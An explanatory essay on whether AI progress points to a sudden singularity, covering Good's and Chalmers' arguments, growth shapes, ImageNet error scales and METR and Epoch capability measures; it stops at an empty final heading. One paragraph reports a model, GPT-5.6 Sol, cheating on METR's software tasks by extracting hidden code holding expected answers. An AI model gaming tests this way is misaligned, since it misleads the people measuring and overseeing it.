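# Does AI capability grow fast enough to produce a sudden singularity?

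## What does the claim of a sudden singularity say?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines begin to improve their own intelligence, each improvement makes the next one easier or quicker, and machine intelligence far surpasses human intelligence. Many writers call this process an intelligence explosion. "Sudden" can mean anything from days to decades. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the last step, from roughly human-level AI to full superintelligence, might take "days rather than years". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives "within decades", though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable.

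The popular version of the claim is that AI systems score higher on tests every year, so their intelligence must be growing exponentially and will soon grow out of control. On this view, the first system to reach that point, or whoever owns it, will then dominate everyone else. The people who developed the idea mostly did not base their arguments on test scores.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

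The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster change in technology and human life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". He gives the idea one sentence, with no date or mechanism, and does not mention intelligent machines.

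In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, expected that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments by Muehlhauser, 2012). The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1959 and again in his widely quoted *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

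*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, used the word "singularity" for a change driven by greater-than-human intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, remarked that von Neumann seemed to have had only normal progress in mind. Vinge saw several routes to such intelligence besides AI programs: computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected an "exponential runaway" to follow, a phrase that conflates exponential growth with growth that becomes infinite in finite time.

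The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with a different argument, based on trends. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he claims that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. At that pace, the world would make a century's worth of progress, measured at the rate of the early 2000s, in 25 years, and about 20,000 years' worth over the twenty-first century. His account includes self-improving machines, but he relies mainly on these trends, and he expects people to merge with the machines rather than be left behind. He dates the singularity to around 2045, according to *The Singularity May Never Be Near* by the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016).

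These dates have a poor record so far. The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine Good expected, and Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that a singularity would come by 2021 but later marked his article obsolete. The missed dates are weak evidence against the mechanism because they depended mostly on guesses about when human-level AI would arrive.

### What the argument rests on

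Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good's argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that the first machine surpasses people at "all the intellectual activities". Machine design enters the argument only as one of those activities. Machines that beat people at some tasks already existed when Good wrote, and he considered them faster and more accurate at routine calculation but less imaginative than people. Such a machine may be unable to design anything, as with a calculator that outdoes every accountant at arithmetic. If the first machine can't design machines, people have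 to build the second one too.

Chalmers breaks the argument into stages, so that an opponent has to pick one and deny it. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
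3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters", because a war or other disaster, a lack of will, or deliberate prevention could stop intelligent systems from using their ability to build others.

For the first premise, he argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people with foresight should manage it faster. For the second, he argues that engineers can usually extend a method that works. He grants an exception if the first human-level AI is a simulated brain, because simulating the brain more exactly will not make it more intelligent. The third premise is Good's argument. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its makers by some margin. Because it is a better designer than they are, it can build a successor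 that is more intelligent than itself by at least the same margin. That successor can do the same, and enough such steps lead to AI++.

The chain holds only if greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis. He considers it the most crucial one in the argument and the best one for an opponent to attack. It could fail because intelligence has a ceiling, because more intelligent systems are not better designers, or because the returns shrink. In his example of shrinking returns, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Such a chain could continue forever without rising more than about 21% above its starting point.

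He also shows that the argument does not require a single quantity called intelligence, only a narrower ability that amplifies itself. His example is programming skill, which would qualify if systems that program better can write systems that program better still. Other abilities would then improve to the extent that they correlate with programming skill, and he finds such a correlation more plausible for doing science than for being happy. This loosens Good's premise considerably, since a machine would have to surpass people only at making better machines of its own kind, not at everything. This weaker premise does little to support the argument from test scores unless the tests measure the self-amplifying ability.

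### Four shapes of growth

Writers on the singularity call almost any fast growth "exponential". Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period, so each doubling takes the same time. In super-exponential growth, the percentage keeps rising. A finite-time singularity is the extreme case of super-exponential growth, where the quantity would pass every finite level before a definite date. Here are four made-up quantities that all start at 1.

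| Year | Linear (add 1 each year) | Exponential (double each year) | Super-exponential (multiply by 2, then 3, then 4…) | Finite-time singularity (5 divided by the years left until year 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | no finite value |

The singular quantity is the slowest of the four for most of the period and catches up with the linear one only at year 4. It then reaches 50 at year 4.9, 500 at year 4.99 and 5,000 at year 4.999. The super-exponential quantity is enormous by year 5, but it is finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research group Forethought, gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continues, the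 measure never becomes infinite, though many readers would expect it to.

A quantity can pass every finite level by a fixed date if each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Chalmers quotes an illustration from Yudkowsky's 1996 article. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research work, and AI systems running on those computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In practice, physical limits prevent the doubling time from shrinking forever. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. If a model has a singularity at some date, the model must stop fitting reality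 before then.

An ordinary exponential, by contrast, has no moment at which it takes off. Kurzweil writes of the "knee of the curve", soon after which the trend "quickly becomes explosive", but the knee's position depends on how many years the chart covers. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year grows at a constant 100% a year. On a ten-year chart, it looks flat until about year 7 and then rises steeply to 1,024. On a twenty-year chart, it looks flat until about year 17, and 1,024 is only a thousandth of the chart's height, too low to distinguish from zero.

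Kurzweil partly concedes this. He describes the knee as the stage at which a trend becomes noticeable, and he says that growth rates stay finite, with no mathematical break. Still, his parable of the lily pads gets something right. The pads double every few days and cover less than 1% of a lake when its owner leaves on holiday. Seven doublings multiply them 128-fold, and he comes home to a covered lake and dead fish. His shock is reasonable, because the pads reached a fixed mark, the size of the lake, while growing exactly as they had before. With AI, the mark might be human ability at some important kind of work.

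"Singularity", like "exponential", is used in several senses. In mathematics it can mean a point where a function grows without limit, as 1/*x* does when *x* shrinks towards zero. Chalmers finds three uses among futurists. The loose one covers any technological change so rapid that nobody can predict its consequences, and the strict one requires speed and intelligence to go to infinity. He adopts the third, which refers to Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not it is infinite. Walsh objects that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, which contains no mathematical singularity. He adds that the shape of the curve depends on the scale, because exponential growth is a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale.

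### Four claims in one

With the shapes apart, the popular claim comes to four statements:

1. AI systems' test scores are rising.
2. The scores reflect intelligence that is growing exponentially.
3. That growth feeds on itself and runs away.
4. The result is an advantage large enough to dominate everyone else.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. Scores on a test can stop rising while the systems go on improving, because no system can score above 100%. Scores can also rise even when the systems have little general intelligence. Kurzweil recalls that the chess champion Garry Kasparov scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. That computer could do very little besides play chess.

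Exponential growth can continue for decades without producing a singularity. Walsh notes that the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1975. Better chips helped engineers design better chips, but this feedback did not shorten the doubling time. Sustaining the doublings also took growing amounts of human labour and money. An exponential trend in AI could likewise result from growing labour and spending.

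Slow growth today would not rule out a runaway later, either. The singular quantity in the table looks weaker than the others for four years. Good's argument derives the feedback directly from a premise about what the first machine can design, without using scores or growth curves.

Even an intelligence explosion might not put anyone in control of the world. Several developers could have one within months of each other, or the leading system might have to wait for factories and experiments, as its rivals would. Bostrom calls a lead big enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". The size of a lead depends on rivals and resources as well as on intelligence. Chalmers includes the capacity to take over the world in a list of abilities, and he says many or most of them do not amplify themselves. An ability that does not amplify itself would grow explosively only to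 the extent that it correlates with one that does.

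## What does a rising accuracy score show about intelligence?

A system that gets half the items on a test right can double its accuracy only once, because no score can exceed 100%. Exponential growth in accuracy therefore soon ends. Image recognition is a good example, since researchers in that field ran the same contest for most of a decade.

### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people sorted by hand into over 20,000 categories. From 2010, an annual contest used about 1.2 million of these photographs, in 1,000 categories. Every team trained its system on the same photographs and then tested it on different ones. The usual score was the "top-5 error", the share of test photographs for which the recorded label was not among the system's five guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014)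 gives the winning errors up to 2014, and a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), gives the later ones. The accuracy and the odds are calculated from these errors.

| Year | Top-5 error | Accuracy | Right answers per wrong one (odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 71.8% | 2.5 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 74.2% | 2.9 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 83.6% | 5.1 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 88.3% | 7.5 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 13.9 |
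| 2015 | 3.57% | 96.4% | 27.0 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 97.75% | 43.4 |

In 2012, accuracy rose by about 13% of its previous level. The jump came from a University of Toronto team that used a deep neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable connections, and by 2013 nearly all the entrants had copied the approach. Another year and a half of growth at the 2012 rate would have taken accuracy past 100%.

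Speech recognition also improved greatly in the same period, and Walsh credits the gains in both fields largely to bigger data sets and deeper networks. The standard measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. It can't fall below zero, so it has the same kind of limit.

The 5.1% human error rate for ImageNet comes from one person. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), which claimed to be the first publication to report a system that beat it, describes how that person worked. The annotator had trained on the contest's validation images to learn which categories existed, and used an interface that displayed 13 example photographs beside each category name. A second annotator in the study by Russakovsky and colleagues had an error rate of 12.0%. The date at which machines "passed humans" depends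 on which annotator they are compared with, since the 2013 winner was already level with the second, while the first stayed ahead until 2015.

People mostly went wrong on fine distinctions, such as those among the contest's 120 dog breeds, or because they did not know that a category was available. A program that has seen every category many times has an advantage in these cases that has little to do with understanding pictures. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* says that the result does not mean that machine vision is better than human vision at recognizing objects in general.

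The organizers retired the classification contest after 2017, but researchers kept using the photographs. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) write in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that accuracy on ImageNet's validation set, with one guess per photograph, is still the most commonly reported score in visual recognition. They labelled the whole set again with a team of seven trained annotators and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the photographs needed more than one label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge, and another labelled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder.

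These figures make the last few points of accuracy hard to interpret. If the contest's test photographs had about as many wrong labels as the validation set, the 2017 winner, with an error of 2.25%, must have included the wrong label among its five guesses for at least four-fifths of the mislabelled photographs. Some of these matches are legitimate, since a system that can't reliably tell two near-identical snakes apart will list both. But a system can also gain points by learning the labellers' habits.

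With the new labels, one-guess accuracy rises by up to 1.2% for conventional image classifiers and by 5–6% for large language models that accept images. Part of that rise comes from more lenient scoring, which accepts any of several valid labels, so the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

Harder tests can also contain many wrong labels, because researchers often build them from items that existing systems fail, and a system can "fail" an item because its label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, one such test, have a wrong label. The exact share is uncertain because the estimate rests partly on a single volunteer's judgement, but a system probably couldn't get close to 100% on such a test by recognising images better.

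### The same progress on different scales

Between 2010 and 2015, the winners' accuracy rose by about a third, their error rate fell to an eighth of its 2010 level, and their odds of a right answer rose more than tenfold, doubling about every 18 months. All three descriptions are correct, so someone can make the same progress look modest by plotting accuracy or exponential by plotting the odds.

Chess has a fourth scale. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, discusses it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Chess players have Elo ratings, which are easiest to understand through a simpler quantity, playing strength. Give every player a strength such that the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that one beats the other. A player three times as strong as an opponent then wins three games for each one lost, if we ignore draws. The Elo rating is the logarithm of this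 strength, stretched so that 400 points mean a tenfold ratio:

difference in rating = 400 × log₁₀(ratio of strengths)

A lead of 100 points therefore means odds of about 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance of winning. A lead of 400 points gives 91%, and 800 points gives 99%.

Suppose a chess program gains 50 Elo points every year. Its rating rises in a straight line. Its strength grows exponentially, by a third each year, doubling about every 29 months. Its winning rate against a fixed opponent that started at the same rating climbs from 50% to 91% in eight years and 99% in sixteen, flattening out as any accuracy score does. These are three measures of the same games. Ord points out that computer chess has improved roughly linearly in Elo, and that some writers contrast this with exponential progress elsewhere, although they could equally call it exponential.

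This weakens one popular argument against a singularity. The argument is that exponential inputs produce only linear growth in intelligence, because computing power grew exponentially for decades while chess ratings rose linearly. That holds if Elo is the right measure of output, but if playing strength is, then output grew exponentially too. We can't tell from the chess record which measure is right, or infer from either one how much better a stronger chess program would be at designing its successor.

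ImageNet results look much like chess ratings when we apply the Elo formula to them. The winners' odds rise from 162 points in 2010 to 573 in 2015, with gains of between 68 and 115 points in each year after 2011. The rise is roughly linear until 2015 and then slows, with only 82 more points over the two years to 2017.

Walsh, who complains that "exponential" depends on the scale, assumes that intelligence can be measured and takes the singularity to mean exponential growth on "an appropriate and reasonable scale". He does not say which scale that is. In practice, the choice depends on the job. Someone sorting holiday photographs cares about accuracy, while someone who has to check and correct the output cares about the error rate, because it determines how much work is left. Neither use gives a reason to treat either scale as a measure of intelligence.

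### What survives a change of scale

A system that beats another on accuracy also has a lower error rate and better odds of answering correctly, so the ranking is the same on all three scales. The choice of scale also doesn't affect when a system passes a given human score. But the shape of the curve depends on the scale, and so does any claim that progress is linear, exponential or speeding up.

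Ord also finds that a finite-time singularity survives, at the same date, when we switch between "similar" measures. He calls two measures similar if whenever either grows without bound, the other does too, as with playing strength and Elo. Switching from a quantity to its logarithm can turn super-exponential growth into ordinary exponential growth, so even a rising growth rate may vanish. But if a quantity passes every finite level before next June, so does its logarithm. Anyone looking for a true mathematical singularity can therefore use either measure.

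The guarantee fails when one of the measures has a ceiling, as accuracy does. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs on average before it makes a mistake. Suppose a system's accuracy rises by one percentage point a year, from 90% to 100%. The system completes an average of 10 tasks per failure at the start, 20 after five years and 100 after nine. After ten years it never fails, so the average is infinite. The average has a finite-time singularity, the same kind of curve as in the last column of the table of growth shapes in the previous section, even though accuracy rose in a straight line.

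In physics, a coordinate singularity is an infinity that comes only from the way someone measures a thing. The early mathematics of black holes had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact. Ord thinks a singularity in the mean time between failures would be of this kind. He says something similar about the time horizon, a popular measure of general AI capability, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in the test, but the system might still be unable to learn on the job or come up with anything original.

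### Why a small gain in accuracy can matter a great deal

However, there is a good argument that the last few percentage points of accuracy are worth more than all the earlier ones in tasks with many steps, where one mistake spoils the whole result.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the mathematics. Assume that a system gets each step right with the same probability *p*, that its errors are independent of one another, and that it never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. To find the length of task it completes half the time, set *p*ⁿ equal to 0.5 and solve for *n*:

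*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

For high accuracies this is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the errors doubles the length.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a test score but makes the longest feasible task ten times longer. The ImageNet winners show the same effect on a smaller scale. If their errors were independent, the 2010 winner would have classified 2 photographs in a row correctly half the time, the 2015 winner 19, and the 2017 winner 30.

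Steady exponential growth in the length of tasks therefore comes with smaller and smaller gains in accuracy per step. For the length to double from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, that accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. An observer who saw only the accuracy scores would conclude that progress in the field was slowing.

The arithmetic seems right to me, and it is a fair reply to anyone who takes a flattening score as proof that AI has stalled. It is much weaker evidence that intelligence is growing exponentially. The number of steps goes to infinity as *p* approaches 1, for the same reason that the mean time between failures does, so a system could reach an infinite number of steps by becoming perfect at one routine operation.

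Sinha and colleagues tested real models on a similarly dull operation. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the experimenters supplied the dictionary and chose the words, the model needed no outside knowledge or plan, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

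The models came from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, ranged from 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. Even so, the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being error-free by the 15th turn. Larger models lasted markedly longer than smaller ones that were just as good at a single step, a difference that a single-step test would have missed.

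In a second experiment, the researchers looked for the longest list of words that a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models failed beyond six words. When the leading models of 2025 reasoned in writing, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The formula implies that GPT-5 was right on about 99.99% of steps and Claude 4 Sonnet on about 99.95%, so a gap of 0.04 percentage points in accuracy corresponds to a fivefold gap in length.

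A short computer program could keep such a total for a million steps without error, and nobody would call it intelligent. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient. Real tasks offer many possible actions at each point and often have more than one correct plan, and many mistakes can be undone.

### A half-life for AI agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same idea to more realistic work. He used results from METR, a research organization that tested AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long each task took people. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task takes a person, so its success rate falls exponentially with task length. An agent with a half-life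 of one hour succeeds at half of the one-hour tasks, a quarter of the two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of the four-hour tasks.

The model has only one adjustable number per agent, yet it fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own two-number curve. It predicts that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best AI model, METR had measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For 99% reliability, the predicted length falls to about a seventieth of the 50% length, so our agent with the one-hour half-life would be that reliable only on tasks of about 52 seconds.

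Ord's explanation was that a long task is a series of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. This again assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them, an assumption that can fail in several ways.

An agent may notice a mistake and fix it, and Ord suspected that people do this better than machines. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would have succeeded at about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%.

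A model's earlier errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues showed this by changing the record of a model's earlier answers to include wrong ones. The more wrong answers they included, the worse the model did at turn 100. This happened even to models with over 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the record had no errors. But for the Qwen3 models that reason before answering, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

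Third, tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which can make a constant failure rate look like a falling one. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a 90% chance. An agent then succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks. At two hours it succeeds at 81% of the easy tasks and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. A half-life of one hour would predict 25%. The agent seems to become more reliable as it works, but only because it has already failed most of the hard tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

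In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind about the constant failure rate and accepted another researcher's analysis, which used a curve with one extra number, called the shape. A shape of 1 means a constant failure rate, and anything lower means that the rate falls during the task. Every model had a shape below 1, mostly around 0.6, and people had a shape of 0.37. The new curve and METR's fit the data about equally well in the middle of the range, but at 99% reliability their estimates of how long a task the agent can handle differ by a factor of 20. Ord calls such figures "deeply uncertain", and a lot of useful work needs at least 99% reliability.

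Even the falling failure rate is now in doubt. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length can't show whether the failure rate falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve with a constant or rising rate. He looks instead at repeated attempts at the same task. If the failure rate is constant, two successful attempts at a one-hour task should be as likely as one successful attempt at a two-hour task. If the two shorter successes are more likely, this suggests that the failure rate rises with length.

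Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model in METR's data. In the older of two data releases, the evidence suggested a rising rate for the five strongest models. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When the analysis included only tasks that people had actually been timed on, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise. The work is a preprint by a single author who relied heavily on AI assistants for the mathematics, code and drafting, and its results depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. A rising rate could also mean only that human working time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a machine.

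As a remedy, Zhao proposes testing agents on the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't allow. The running-total experiment does vary the length of a single task, and the models that answered directly made more errors per step as they went on. Nobody yet knows whether agents doing real software work behave the same way.

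## Is AI capability growing exponentially, and is the growth speeding up?

Most of the public evidence on how fast AI is improving comes from two measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organization Epoch AI maintains. Neither has an upper limit, so both avoid the main problem with accuracy scores. Progress on both sped up around 2024, but it is much harder to tell whether it has sped up again since then.

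### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can score. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, an average that one very slow person can't dominate. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

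chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and *k* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, warns against some common misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster. The people METR times are more like new hires, who need longer than experienced employees because they don't know the project, so an agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours.

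The AI critic Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR drew its human testers from a small, biased sample of its peers. Both objections are serious if we want to know what a two-hour horizon means for office work, but they matter less for the growth rate. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. An error would distort the trend only if it were proportionally larger or smaller for longer tasks. METR's estimates could have this problem, because it has timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

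### From four minutes to more than 16 hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and released it as Time Horizon 1.1. The first five rows below come from that release. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), and the last two rows come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

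| Model | Released or tested | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
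| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours | – |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. According to METR's note on its modelling assumptions, the correction lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from roughly 14 hours to roughly 12. The January figures in the table predate this change.

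The speed of growth depends on where the count starts and on which tasks METR uses:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

For the earliest models, the new series reuses the old estimates. On the old tasks, horizons grew about tenfold a year from 2024, so changing the tasks was enough to raise the growth rate from tenfold to 17-fold a year. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepens the trend line. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But growth is also faster in the later periods on the old tasks, so the new tasks don't fully explain the speed-up.

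The test is also running out of hard tasks. METR needs many tasks that an agent fails to find the length at which it fails half the time, but only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the set "nearly saturated", and METR now marks any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. At a doubling time of 89 days, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covers about eleven months of progress. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 may be a statistical artefact.

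METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon is 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats such attempts. These figures differ by more than four doublings, and METR considers neither a reliable measure of what the model can do.

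METR has since added harder tasks, in an update published on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some would take people far longer than anything in the original set, and some are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

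### Half the time or four times in five

METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is surprisingly short for some models. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Ord's half-life model predicts 93 minutes, about a third of the 50% horizon. GPT-5 fell short of the prediction by less, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when METR published the results.

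So as tasks get longer, the success rate falls more slowly than the half-life model predicts. The agent fails some short tasks and completes some very long ones. Much of this probably comes from differences between tasks rather than from random slips. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, the agent would succeed six times out of six on only one task in 64. A 50% horizon therefore depends largely on which tasks the agent can do at all, and retrying a task it can't do won't help.

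The two horizons can also grow at different speeds. In the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon rose about fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled, from 15 minutes to 27. At the end of 2025, someone could have argued for a boom from METR's 50% horizon or a near standstill from its 80% horizon. The 80% horizon then caught up, reaching four hours with Claude Mythos Preview, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon has risen about sixteenfold and the 50% horizon at least as much.

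The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's time horizon as the longest task at which it is still more reliable than people, instead of using a fixed success rate. On METR's data, this horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The faster doubling doesn't necessarily indicate an explosion in capability, because the horizon becomes infinite once a model is at least as reliable as people at every task length. As with the mean time between failures, a small improvement could be enough to make it infinite.

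### What a straight line on the ECI stands for

According to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the ECI combines 37 benchmarks. Epoch combines them using item response theory, a method from the design of school exams that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Two models can then be compared even if they were tested on partly different benchmarks, which matters because few models have been tested on all 37. A simple average of the scores would also flatten out as models reached the top of the easier benchmarks.

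Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the equation for a mathematics index that it built on the same scale:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *d*)))

The model's ability is *θ*, the question's difficulty is *d*, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The ECI uses the same kind of curve, but for the score on a whole benchmark instead of the chance of answering one question correctly. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

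In this equation, the odds of a right answer are e^(*a*(*θ* − *d*)), so each added point of ability multiplies the odds on a given question by the same factor. A straight line on the index therefore means exponential growth in the odds, as with Elo ratings in chess. Naam also mentions a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would grow roughly sevenfold a year, doubling about every four months.

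Neither translation makes the odds or the task length the true measure of capability. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no existing scale has units that each stand for the same amount of capability, as degrees do for temperature. The single score also hides uneven progress. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. But in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, where Fable 5.1 has 167.

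### Epoch's tests for acceleration

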